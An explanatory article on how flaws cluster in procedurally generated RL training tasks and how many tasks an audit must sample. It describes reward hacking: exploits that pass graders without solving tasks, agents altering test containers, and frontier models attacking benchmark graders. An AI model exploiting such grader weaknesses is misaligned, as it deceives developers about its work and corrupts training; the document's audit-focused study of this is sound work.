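# Clustered flaws in procedurally generated training tasks and how many tasks an audit must sample

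## What are procedurally generated training tasks, and what can an audit of a sample tell you?

Procedurally generated training tasks are problems that a computer program writes in bulk for training AI models. A person writes the program once, and it fills in numbers, names or whole puzzle layouts at random to produce as many problems as needed. A second piece of code checks the answers. AI developers use these tasks, alongside hand-made ones, for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a problem, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A few hundred programs can generate hundreds of thousands of tasks, so a mistake in one program can spoil many tasks. Reading 100,000 tasks at ten minutes each would take about 17,000 hours, so an auditor who wants to know whether a collection is sound reads a sample and has to decide how large it should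 be.

### From generator to reward

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI. In the training loop they describe, a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The grader is usually a program, such as a unit test, but is sometimes another language model working from a rubric. The training code then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

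Many current methods score several attempts at the same prompt and compare them. NVIDIA used 16 attempts per prompt for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, group relative policy optimization, which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the other three score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The calculation doesn't check whether the success deserved its score, so if the grader was wrong about that attempt, training reinforces a wrong answer and gives it the largest weight in the group.

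In an example from the documentation of *Reasoning Gym*, an open-source library that generates training tasks, a user requests the problem type "leg counting", a size of 10 and a random seed of 42. The seed fixes the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same output. The program returns ten questions with stored answers. One question is how many legs a sea slug and a deer have in total, and the stored answer is 4. Another is the total for a crab, two lobsters, a human, a cow and a bee, and the stored answer is 42. The `max_animals` setting can make the sums longer, and the `score_answer` function takes a model's reply and returns the reward.

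A generator is a program that produces many tasks by filling in parameters or seeds. Each task is one concrete problem, with its starting state and its grader. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with conflicting arguments, describes its generator as a function that takes one of 12 task types, one of 15 difficulty configurations, two orderings and a seed, and returns one problem. The generator also tests candidate problems and discards those that lack the intended structure. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) uses much the same scheme for a collection of 50 generators, each of which takes a seed and a difficulty setting and returns a prompt, a reference answer, descriptive data and a scoring function.

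The harness is the code that runs the model, presents the task and passes the output to the grader. A whole collection of tasks often shares one harness.

Terminology varies. Graders are often called verifiers. Reasoning Gym calls a whole generator a "task", so each of its 100-odd tasks is a generator. Prime Intellect, a company that provides infrastructure for AI training, uses "harness" only for the program the model works in, such as a coding agent.

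All tasks that share a given generator or grader form a family. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* (July 2026) includes a toy example, written to explain the software, in which one template generates 100 tasks of the form "What is i + i?", for i from 0 to 99. One line of grading code checks whether the model's last reply exactly matches the stored number. A model that answered "6." instead of "6" to the question about 3 + 3 would earn nothing, and it would fail the other 99 tasks too if it ended those answers with a full stop. Larger collections also use the same code to generate or grade many tasks. A task can belong to several families at once, since generators may share a grader and graders may share a library.

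### How large the collections are

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of over 100 task generators, each with a grader. The number of tasks they can produce has no fixed limit. The paper's table of categories adds up to 102 generators: 32 algorithmic, 18 for games, 14 for pattern recognition and related puzzles, 11 for arithmetic, and 27 spread over algebra, code, geometry, graphs, induction and logic. Sileo and colleagues counted 105 in the later version they examined. Some of a generator's parameters set the difficulty (such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word), some change the structure of the problem, and some alter only its presentation, such as the names of the characters in a puzzle. Developers of large models also train on the library. For example, NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists it among the sources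 for a training run with 21 environments and 37 datasets.

A generator can produce an unlimited number of tasks, so an auditor can't define its flaw rate until someone fixes the settings and the number of tasks to draw. The rate also depends on how generators are mixed. The library lets a user combine leg counting with one other generator and give leg counting twice the weight, so that it supplies two thirds of the tasks. If leg counting had a faulty grader, increasing its weight would increase the share of bad tasks in the mixture, even if the code stayed the same. An audit result therefore applies to a particular list of tasks, or to the particular settings and weights used to generate them.

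Prime Intellect's own collection, described in *Scaling Agentic RL* (also from July 2026), has more tasks and is much less uniform. It consists of 23 task sets that share one programming interface. Of its approximately 365,000 tasks, roughly 198,000 are in software engineering, 28,600 in operating a computer by text commands, and 137,600 in searching the web and the research literature. The sets range from 50 to 83,519 tasks, and the three largest contain just over half of all the tasks.

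Most of these tasks did not come from a seeded generator like the leg-counting one. SWE-rebench V2 mined its tasks from code changes on GitHub, and SWE-smith planted bugs in working software and kept the tests that caught them. OpenSWE even stores a separate evaluation script for every task. But tasks throughout the collection still share code. Prime Intellect kept each set's original grading method, which for SWE-rebench V2 means one log parser (the code that reads the test results) per language ecosystem. The set has 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, so if each language has its own parser, a parser serves about 1,600 tasks on average. In the search sets, the grader is often a language model with a fixed instruction, and all 11,677 OpenSeeker questions use the same one. An auditor of this collection will often find it more useful to group tasks into families by shared grader than by shared generator.

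### What counts as a flaw

A flaw is a defect that makes a task reward wrong work (a false acceptance) or reject correct work (a false rejection). Sileo and colleagues found a false acceptance in Reasoning Gym, where one grader gave full credit to any answer that was not empty. They also found a source of false rejections in SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. One generator's printed constraints could contradict its stored solution, so a model could satisfy every constraint and still be marked wrong.

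Some cases are harder to classify. The sample shortest-path problem that Stojanovski and colleagues print asks for a sequence of directions through a grid, then ends by asking for the length of the path. The stored answer is "up right right", but a model that answers "3" has followed the problem's last instruction. Two careful reviewers might disagree about whether this is a flaw or merely clumsy wording. Auditors have to settle such questions before they count anything, because the rule they adopt changes the rate they report.

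An audit is an inspection that classifies each task examined as flawed or sound. Automatic checks can find some flaws. Prime Intellect runs the reference solution of a software task, which must pass, and then an empty attempt, which must fail. This catches broken tests and tasks that give credit for doing nothing, but it cannot catch a test that requires one particular error message, because the reference solution contains that message. *Veritas* (2026), which covers the official graders of six benchmarks, sets a stricter standard of proof. An AI agent reads the grader's source code and proposes answers it expects the grader to score incorrectly, and a defect counts as confirmed only after such an answer has run against the real grader. The graders were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient.

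### Three things an audit may want to know

An auditor who draws a simple random sample picks tasks from the whole collection with equal chance, ignoring families. How useful the sample is depends on what the auditor wants to learn.

An audit can aim to estimate the flaw rate, p, which is the share of all tasks in the collection that are flawed. A laboratory needs this figure to judge how much of its training signal is wrong, or whether a purchased collection is worth its price. The share of flawed tasks in the sample estimates p, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n) for n independent tasks. If 5% of the collection is flawed, a sample of 299 tasks estimates p to within about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Getting within one point takes about 1,825 tasks.

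An auditor may instead want only a good chance of finding at least one flaw, if flaws occur at a rate that matters. This suits a yes-or-no check before training, and it requires sampling few tasks when flaws are common.

The people who maintain the code want a list of the distinct faulty programs so that they can repair them. The number of flawed tasks is a poor estimate of the number of faulty programs, because fifteen flawed tasks in a sample may come from one broken grader or from fifteen.

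### The baseline when tasks are independent

For the yes-or-no gate there is a simple rule. If a share p of the tasks is flawed, a task drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, so that the verdict on one task does not alter the odds for the next, all n of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean sample the auditor asks how high p could have been without making that result a surprise. Taking "surprise" to mean a chance of one in twenty, the upper bound on p solves

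(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Solving the equation for n gives the number of tasks an audit must sample, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For p = 0.01 the result is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 tasks. A handy approximation is p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3.

| Flaw rate to rule out | Tasks needed, all of them sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

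Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same number, 299, for a different kind of test, in which an evaluator sends harmful requests to a model and counts the harmful replies. She credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and says it requires the trials to be approximately independent.

The 95% in this rule means that if the true flaw rate is 1% or more, at most one such audit in twenty will find no flaws. It is not the probability that this particular collection's flaw rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. The rule also fails many good collections. With a true flaw rate of 0.5%, half the limit, all 299 sampled tasks are sound only about 22% of the time. To pass good collections more reliably, an auditor needs a larger sample and a rule that allows a few flawed tasks.

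The figure of 299 also depends on the reviewer noticing every flaw. If the reviewer notices the flaw in a flawed task with probability s, the review sensitivity, the chance of a finding on each draw drops from p to p × s. At a sensitivity of 80%, an audit for a 1% flaw rate needs 373 tasks instead of 299.

### Two invented collections

None of these formulas has a term for families. Comparing two hypothetical collections can show whether that matters. Each has 100,000 tasks divided into 200 families of 500, and the flaws in each flawed family come from one faulty program. The collections differ only in how the flaws are spread.

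| | Collection A (invented) | Collection B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Families with at least one flawed task | 10 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Flawed tasks in each of those families | 500 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Flawed tasks in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flaw rate | 5% | 5% |

We would expect a collection like A if graders accept any answer, and one like B if generators fail only at certain settings. The collections differ in the share of flawed families, π, which is 5% in A and 50% in B. They also differ in the within-family flaw rate, q, which is the share of tasks in a flawed family that have the flaw. It is 100% in A and 10% in B. If all families are the same size, the overall flaw rate is p = π × q, which is 5% in both collections.

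An engineer would have ten programs to repair in A and a hundred in B. The auditor, who doesn't know this in advance, may draw tasks from the whole collection or pick some families and read several tasks in each. Statisticians compare such plans by their design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the plan divided by its variance under simple random sampling of the same number of tasks. The baseline rule depends only on the flaw rate, so it gives a sample size of 59 tasks for both collections, though one size may not suit both.

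## Why do flaws cluster in tasks that share code?

Several pieces of code run between a generator's random seed and the reward, and most of them are shared by many tasks. A mistake in one of them affects every task where the faulty line makes a difference. That may be all of a generator's tasks, a few per cent of them, or tasks from dozens of generators.

### The layers of a sorting task

A simple number-sorting exercise has all the layers that matter. It is one of 400 hand-built environments used to train language models in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026). *RLVE* defines an environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. Here, the template and problem generator together make up the generator, and the verifier is the grader.

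The sorting template prints a list of numbers with an instruction to return them in ascending order, on one line, separated by spaces. At difficulty level d, the problem generator creates a list of roughly 3 × 1.1^d random numbers, which gives about 3 numbers at level 0, 9 at level 12 and 20 at level 20. The reward is −1.0 if the verifier can't read the reply as a list of numbers, and −0.5 if the list has the wrong length. Otherwise the verifier counts the number of positions, x, that match a list sorted by a program, and the reward is (x/N)^10, where N is the length of the list. A model that swaps two numbers in a list of ten gets 0.8^10, or about 0.11.

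The faults in the next six paragraphs are invented, one for each layer.

If the template that words the sorting tasks called for descending order while the grader still sorted in ascending order, the grader would reject correct work on almost every sorting task. The other 399 environments have their own templates and would be unaffected.

Suppose the code that computes the reference answer sorts the list with a routine that also removes duplicates. For the list 7, 3, 7, the reference answer becomes "3 7". A model that correctly replies "3 7 7" gets −0.5 for having one number too many, and a model that replies "3 7" gets full marks. Lists without repeated numbers are graded correctly.

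The *output parser* is the code that finds the answer in the model's reply. If it recognised digits but ignored minus signs, it would read "-5 2 8" as 5, 2, 8, and a correct answer would score (2/3)^10, or about 0.02. Another environment in the suite asks for a path through a graph, also as whole numbers separated by spaces. If the two environments shared this parser, the path tasks would contain the same faulty line, but it would never affect them because their vertices are numbered from 0 upwards.

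*Scoring rule.* If the grader skipped the length check and divided x by the length of the reply instead of the length of the list, a model could write down only the smallest number and score 1/1. Such a reply would earn full marks on every sorting task.

*Container image.* Graders often run inside a container, which is created from an image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its libraries. Suppose fifty environments shared an image that lacked a library their graders needed, and the surrounding code turned the resulting error into a reward of −1.0. Every answer to every task in those environments would fail.

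If the harness cut off replies after a fixed number of words, tasks with short lists would still work, but tasks with long lists would fail, as would tasks with long answers in any other environment.

A missing library is easy to notice, since even the reference solution fails, but faults in the container or the harness can be much harder to spot. *Veritas* describes an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the model's agent or its patch could modify, and then relied on the output. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, lists other harness faults from her years of reading training records: a cache that returns old data, state left over from one attempt that affects the next, and timeouts that silently return a default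 value. She gives no counts. In her example, the cache returns old data only under load, so an auditor who runs tasks one at a time would probably never trigger the fault.

### Faults that hit a whole family and faults that hit part of one

The wording fault and the scoring fault spoil essentially all sorting tasks, so the within-family flaw rate q is close to 1. One careful look at one task is enough to find them. With the duplicate-removing routine, q depends on how often a list contains a repeat. If the generator draws whole numbers evenly from 0 to 99, the same faulty line has these effects:

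| Difficulty level | Numbers in the list (about) | Lists with a repeated number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3% |
| 12 | 9 | 31% |
| 20 | 20 | 87% |

Both kinds of fault occur in real collections. One example is the Reasoning Gym grader that gave full credit to any non-empty answer. Sileo and colleagues traced the fault to a line that converts both the model's answer and the stored answer, which is "True" or "False", into truth values. Python converts any non-empty text to true, even the word "False", so any non-empty answer matches the stored one and q is 1.

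SynLogic's futoshiki generator could print constraints that contradicted its solution. Futoshiki puzzles are number grids with "less than" and "greater than" signs between cells. The generator fills in a valid grid, then picks each sign at random without checking the cells beside it, so each sign is wrong half the time. With the default four signs, only one puzzle in sixteen is consistent with its stored solution, so q is about 94%. With one sign, q would be 50%.

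Other faults that Sileo and colleagues found appear only under certain conditions. A calendar generator in Reasoning Gym prints the starting year for both ends of an interval, which is wrong only when the interval runs past New Year. A geometry generator is supposed to produce a convex polygon but checks only that the missing angle is positive. This check can be inadequate only when the polygon has four or more sides. A SynLogic scheduling puzzle mishandles one rule about time zones, so its labels are unreliable whenever the generator includes that rule.

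A shared grader can also have a small q when it is a language model. *Veritas* audited 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and one model judges all of them. Given the same input twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, yet it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40. All the tasks share the judge's weaknesses, but each weakness shows on only 8 to 20% of them.

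In software testing, *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines a program's failure rate as the share of possible inputs on which it fails, which corresponds to q, and its failure pattern as the way those inputs are spread over the range. The pattern can be a block (a compact region), a strip (a long, narrow region) or scattered points. A fault that appears only above a certain list length forms a block. For lists of two numbers, the duplicate fault forms a strip along the diagonal where both numbers are equal. According to *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), failing inputs often lie in contiguous regions, and blocks and strips are probably more common than scattered points. Flaws can therefore also cluster within a family, at particular settings, so an auditor who reads ten tasks generated at one setting learns little about other settings.

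### How difficulty schedules move training away from what was audited

Many training runs change a generator's settings as training proceeds. In *RLVE*, each environment starts at level 0, and the top level rises by one, with no upper limit, whenever the model gets at least 90% of attempts right at the current top. Tasks come from the four highest levels reached so far, so the easy ones eventually disappear. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments together, the top levels at step 400 ranged from 0 to 12 across environments.

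With the duplicate-removing fault, an auditor who reads ten sorting tasks at level 0 has a 74% chance of seeing no list with a repeat and concluding that the generator is fine. By the time training reaches level 12, the window covers levels 9 to 12, so none of the training tasks come from the level the auditor checked. Lists at these levels have about 7 to 9 numbers, and up to 31% of the tasks are flawed.

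The flaw also interferes with the difficulty schedule. Under the default settings, *RLVE* can check the model's accuracy after as few as eight problems. If one of the eight lists has a repeat, a model that sorts perfectly scores 87.5%, and the difficulty level doesn't rise. With nine numbers per list, that model would pass only about 5% of these checks, while a model that had learned to drop duplicates would pass them all. A grader that accepts wrong answers inflates the measured accuracy, so the difficulty rises faster than the model's ability.

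*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) uses a similar loop for tasks in which an agent works with software tools. After each round, the system makes a type of difficulty easier if the model succeeds less than 30% of the time and harder if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. These adjustments change the structure of the tasks as well as their size, for example by adding more misleading records to a database. Noronha and colleagues check for grading defects separately when they analyse the model's failures, so that the loop doesn't treat a broken grader as a hard task.

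Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, give some evidence of what happens outside the tested range. They had a language model write generators for planning problems, such as moving packages by truck, and tested each generator on 200 problems, which in most domains had between 15 and 60 objects. Every selected generator passed all 200 tests. They then requested much larger problems, with an average of 1,125 objects. With extra constraints on the problems, six of the nine generators still delivered everything, but the one for the Spanner domain delivered 73% of the problems requested and the one for Rovers only 43%. A request also fails if the generator runs too slowly, so the 57% of Rovers requests that failed is an upper limit on the share of unsound problems in that domain. Size doesn't explain all the failures, since the Rovers generator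 also missed 17% of the requests in the easiest set, where problems averaged 33 objects.

Some defects become rarer as tasks get harder. One of Müller and colleagues' tests rejects problems whose goal is already met at the start. The equivalent in sorting is a list that is already in order, since a model can earn full marks by copying it. If the numbers are all different and randomly ordered, one in six lists of three is already sorted, compared with one in 362,880 lists of nine.

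Auditors therefore need to define "default" settings carefully. Sileo and colleagues counted only defects that affect default generation, so they mentioned but did not count a flaw in a SynLogic puzzle about liars. The puzzle appears correct in its basic mode, but in its extended mode the code treats "at least one person lies" as the opposite of "at least one person tells the truth". Both are true when one person lies and another doesn't. Another SynLogic generator, which is meant to place stars on a grid so that no two touch, has a flaw in its default settings. For its default 4 × 4 grid, it skips its own validity check and returns a fixed solution in which two stars touch diagonally.

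### What grader bugs look like

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists eleven short, ordinary mistakes in graders and tests what they let through. When checking arithmetic answers, a grader may take the first number anywhere in the reply, or overlook that the reply gives two contradictory final answers. When checking tool calls, the structured text with which a model operates another program, it may confirm that the required fields exist but ignore their values. For programming tasks, it may run only the tests that the model can see, or accept a program that prints the expected output without computing it.

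Ray wrote a buggy grader and a strict one for each of the three kinds of task. He then generated wrong replies by systematically altering answers, a technique called fuzzing, and ran both graders on the same replies. Over ten runs with different seeds, the buggy graders accepted these shares of the wrong replies:

| Kind of task | Wrong replies per run | Accepted by the buggy grader | Accepted by the strict grader |
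|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Programming | 100 | 56% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs himself and designed the replies to exploit them, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice. The strict graders' rates of zero apply only to the replies he generated. The experiment is more informative about how concentrated the errors are, since a few lines of code accounted for all of them in the arithmetic grader. When Ray added checks to that grader one at a time, requiring replies to mark their final answer cut the accepted wrong replies from 100 to 28 out of 120, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the other 28.

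The pattern also appeared in software that Ray had not written. He ran the open-source grader math-verify on 60 wrong replies, and it accepted 10. All 10 were of one type, in which the right number appears in the text but not as a marked final answer. This is a defect only if the task requires a marked answer, as Ray's strict grader does. A stricter open-source grader accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 replies in the full set, compared with 90 for math-verify.

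These percentages are shares of replies, whereas q is a share of tasks. A grader that takes the first number it finds can be exploited on every task it grades, so all of those tasks are flawed and q is 1. It still grades most ordinary replies correctly, so an auditor who tries a few typical wrong answers may see nothing unusual. Such a fault lowers the review sensitivity s, and drawing more tasks from the same family helps little if the auditor tries the same kinds of reply each time.

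Training tends to exploit bugs that an audit missed. Ray ran a search that picked replies from a fixed pool, using only the rewards as feedback. With the buggy arithmetic grader, the search found a rewarded wrong reply within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. A very simple learning algorithm that chose among reply templates reached an average reward of 0.97 on arithmetic, though only 17% of its replies were correct under the strict grader. Ray did not train a language model, so it is unknown how quickly one would find the same bugs.

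### One task, several families

A sorting task belongs to several families, each made up of the tasks that share its generator, parser, container image or harness. Some of these families are nested. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three layers of images for a benchmark built from real software repairs. One base image supports every task, about 60 environment images supply different versions of Python and its packages, and each task has its own image. Epoch AI counted 850 tasks from the web framework Django that use 12 environment images, or about 70 tasks per image.

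Developers have good reasons to run many tasks on the same image. *SWE-smith* (2025) uses 125 images, one per software project at a fixed version, for more than twenty times as many tasks as SWE-bench. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a pipeline for command-line tasks that uses nine shared images, which saves storage and the work of repairing a separate setup for each task. But if the tasks are spread evenly, a fault in one of those nine images can affect about a ninth of them.

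Other families overlap. Suppose 40 of 400 generators use the parser that ignores minus signs, and between none and half of each generator's answers contain negative numbers. An auditor who groups tasks by generator will see up to 40 mildly flawed families that seem unrelated. An auditor who groups them by parser will see the same flaws in one family, and an engineer can fix them all with one change. The amount of clustering an auditor measures therefore depends on which layer defines the families.

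### What weakens clustering

If each task has its own grader, a mistake in one grader affects only that task. The benchmark Agents' Last Exam works this way, and *Veritas* confirmed defects in the graders of 27 of its 82 audited tasks. One accepts a data-processing job that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer". Another passes a medical survival analysis in which random numbers replace the survival times. Having separate graders doesn't necessarily mean having fewer flaws, but it does make finding one flaw less useful for locating the next.

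Tasks mined from individual code changes are also less alike than tasks from one generator. Each SWE-bench task comes from a different repair to a real project and uses the tests that belong to that repair, but the tasks share the log parser, the code that reads the test results. *UTBoost* (2025) found that this parser misread many results, in one case by taking a message printed during testing for the name of a test. A corrected parser changed the stored lists of expected test results for 271 of the 500 tasks (54%) in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the errors were in two projects, Django and the mathematics library SymPy. A corrected list doesn't always change whether a solution passes, so the share of tasks with wrong verdicts may be well below 54%.

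Programs can also share mistakes without sharing code. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to common design choices, similar reasoning and ambiguous specifications that people read in the same way.

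Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They kept 48 programs that had each passed 200 random tests and ran them all on a million more. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests.

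All 48 programs followed one specification, whereas graders for different tasks follow different ones, so separately written graders may overlap less. Some overlap will probably remain when one language model writes them all from similar instructions. Zeng and colleagues tried to have language models build environments for *RLVE* and found that, without human help, it was hard to get unambiguous wording, reliable generators and graders that handle varied replies. If a model tends to repeat the same mistake, such as failing to handle ties, the tasks it writes form a loose family even though they share no code.

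## How strongly do flaws cluster in collections that have been audited?

Clustering varies widely among audited collections. A single flaw often affects every task when all tasks run through one grader or harness, while flaws spread more evenly when each task has its own tests. Statisticians measure clustering with the intra-family correlation, ρ, the share of the variance in "flawed or not" that lies between families. It is 0 if flaws are equally common in every family, and 1 if each family is wholly flawed or wholly sound. The audits publish counts rather than ρ, but some counts are detailed enough to calculate it.

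### Faulty generators in Reasoning Gym and SynLogic

The most direct evidence about generators comes from Sileo and colleagues, who examined all 105 generators registered in Reasoning Gym, as well as those of SynLogic. Language models read the source code, sample problems, stored answers and graders. In a separate check, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted problems from the two lowest difficulty levels, where a failure is more likely to come from a defect than from the problem's difficulty. A stronger model and then a person reviewed every case in which it earned less than full reward. The researchers reproduced each confirmed failure and reduced it to a minimal example.

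They found major defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym generators, or 12%:

| Kind of defect | Generators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scoring | 4 | A planning grader skips invalid moves and ignores conflicts between simultaneous moves |
| Stored answer wrong, or not determined by the problem | 8 | A logic generator labels some invalid syllogisms as valid |
| Prompt and stored answer follow different rules | 1 | A generator prints powers of negative numbers without brackets, so (−2)² appears as −2² |

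An audit of SynLogic found nine faulty generators. Seven could store invalid answers. The Minesweeper generator could leave out mines that the clues imply, and a word-sorting generator could print one list of words but base the reasoning on another.

In both counts, Sileo and colleagues left out generators that store only one answer to a problem that may have several valid ones. Ten SynLogic generators fall into this group, and a suitable grader could accept the other answers. Six Reasoning Gym generators also fall into it, but their supplied graders reject the other valid answers. In one of the six, the model has to propose an input for a program, and the grader never runs the program on it. An auditor who counts every rejection of a correct answer as a flaw would put the figure at 19 of 105, or 18%.

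These counts give the share of flawed families, π, but not the within-family flaw rate, q, which has a large effect on ρ. Assuming all 13 generators have the same q and every generator in the library supplies the same number of tasks, ρ would be 1 at q = 100%, 0.47 at q = 50% and 0.09 at q = 10%.

Some defects affect a larger share of a generator's tasks than others. The grader that accepts any non-empty answer spoils all of its tasks, while a family-tree generator goes wrong only when one person is a parent of the other's spouse. If one generator were wholly flawed and the other twelve were flawed on a tenth of their tasks, only 2.1% of all tasks would be flawed, but ρ would be 0.50, because the one bad generator would supply almost half of the flawed tasks. With one wholly flawed generator among the 13, no combination of rates for the other twelve brings ρ below about 0.4. Flaws therefore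 cluster strongly by generator in this library, at least at the default settings and with equal weights.

The audit probably missed some defects, since the attempted problems came only from the easiest levels and faults can appear at harder ones. Sileo and colleagues, who built a competing collection, caution that their review of the other two was neither independent nor blinded, and they don't treat it as a ranking of quality.

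### One flaw, a whole benchmark

Benchmarks for AI agents usually run all their tasks through one harness, and some of their flaws affect every task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called BenchJack. It works out how a benchmark grades its tasks, searches the code for weaknesses and writes an exploit, a program that collects reward without solving anything. They ran it on ten benchmarks with between 17 and 5,030 tasks each. It reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark.

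Not all of the 219 flaws let a model earn reward it doesn't deserve. Unneeded internet access, for example, may do no harm if nothing useful is online. The exploits are firmer evidence because BenchJack had to run them through each benchmark's official scoring. On nine of the ten benchmarks, an exploit earned reward on at least 90% of the tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. There, the exploit worked on every task in one subset, dbbench, so the exploitable tasks were still grouped by family.

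In six of the ten benchmarks, the harness did not separate the model's working environment from the grader, relied on test output that the model could alter, or did both. Wang and colleagues found more faults in the scoring logic than in the separation of model and grader, but a model would usually have to exploit the scoring faults one task at a time.

If a harness fault affects all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an auditor who compares families within the benchmark will find no differences, and ρ is undefined because nothing varies. The clustering appears only in a comparison with benchmarks that lack the fault. In principle, an auditor could find the fault by examining any one of the 500 tasks.

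KernelBench, which tests models on writing fast code for graphics processors, has the same structure on a smaller scale. As Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, all 100 tasks at its first level share one grader, which compiles the submitted code, compares the output's shape and values with a reference, and measures the running time. The tasks differ only in the computation required, so a fault in the grader's timing component can produce a false speedup on all 100.

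For this reason, Zhong and colleagues tested the grader in detail on only one task, multiplying square matrices. Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked it 49 times without hints and succeeded in 76% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of its 49 attempts. Every change kept in the final improved grader for this task came from work on 13 other tasks, which is further evidence that all the tasks shared these weaknesses.

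However, a flaw that affects every task isn't always easy to notice. The KernelBench grader has another weakness in how it measures the reference program's running time. In 49 attempts on a pooling task, attackers who could not see the grader's code never found this weakness, while attackers who could read the code exploited it twice. The flaw rate here is 100%, but the review sensitivity, s, is close to zero for reviewers who cannot see the code.

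A shared grader can also fail on only some tasks, as the MCP-Atlas judge does. *Veritas* also reports that the judge found fault with the reference answer itself on 25 of the 500 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. An auditor who knows that the tasks share a judge can look there for the cause of a bad verdict, but can't infer from one bad verdict that most of the others are wrong.

### Differences between datasets

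Prime Intellect published counts from which one can calculate ρ for a looser kind of family, the dataset. After running its checks with reference fixes, and in some cases with empty attempts, it removed the software tasks that did not give a reliable result:

| Dataset | Tasks before checking | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 2,979 | 14.8% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 56 | 1.2% |
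| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 109 | 2.5% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,471 | 52.5% |
| All four | 33,894 | 5,615 | 16.6% |

Across all the tasks, the variance of "removed or not" is 0.166 × 0.834, or 0.138. The average variance within datasets, weighted by size, is 0.114. The remaining 0.024 is variance between datasets, which is about 0.17 of the total (0.024/0.138).

This figure is fragile because it comes from only four datasets. It drops to 0.04 without Multi-SWE and rises to 0.30 if all four datasets are weighted equally. The checks also differed. For R2E-Gym and SWE-Lego, Prime Intellect retried failing reference fixes up to ten times, whereas Multi-SWE tasks had to get through two separate passes and a filter that removed tasks an empty attempt could pass. Differences in the checks may therefore explain some of the gap between 1% and 53%.

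Most of the reasons Prime Intellect gives for removing tasks are broken container images, tests that depend on the network, outdated expected results and tests that give different results on different runs. These flaws can deny reward to correct work or add noise, so a removed task is not necessarily exploitable. Only tasks that pass without any edit give reward for no work.

Flaws also seem to cluster within datasets. Most of the 56 tasks removed from R2E-Gym used timing-sensitive or network-sensitive tests from two networking projects, aiohttp and tornado. In SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect dropped entire programming languages because their container images were broken throughout. It kept 6,275 of 32,079 tasks after this and other filters. Treating that dataset as a fifth family would raise the share of variance to 0.46, but the 25,804 discarded tasks may include sound ones in the dropped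 languages, so their number is a poor measure of the flaw rate.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives a fairer comparison for exploitable flaws. Rajan had the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, attack four benchmarks in almost the same way, once with only the information a model would normally have and once with the tests visible. An attack counted only if its result passed the official grader but failed an extra test or corrected grader that accepted the reference solution.

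| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

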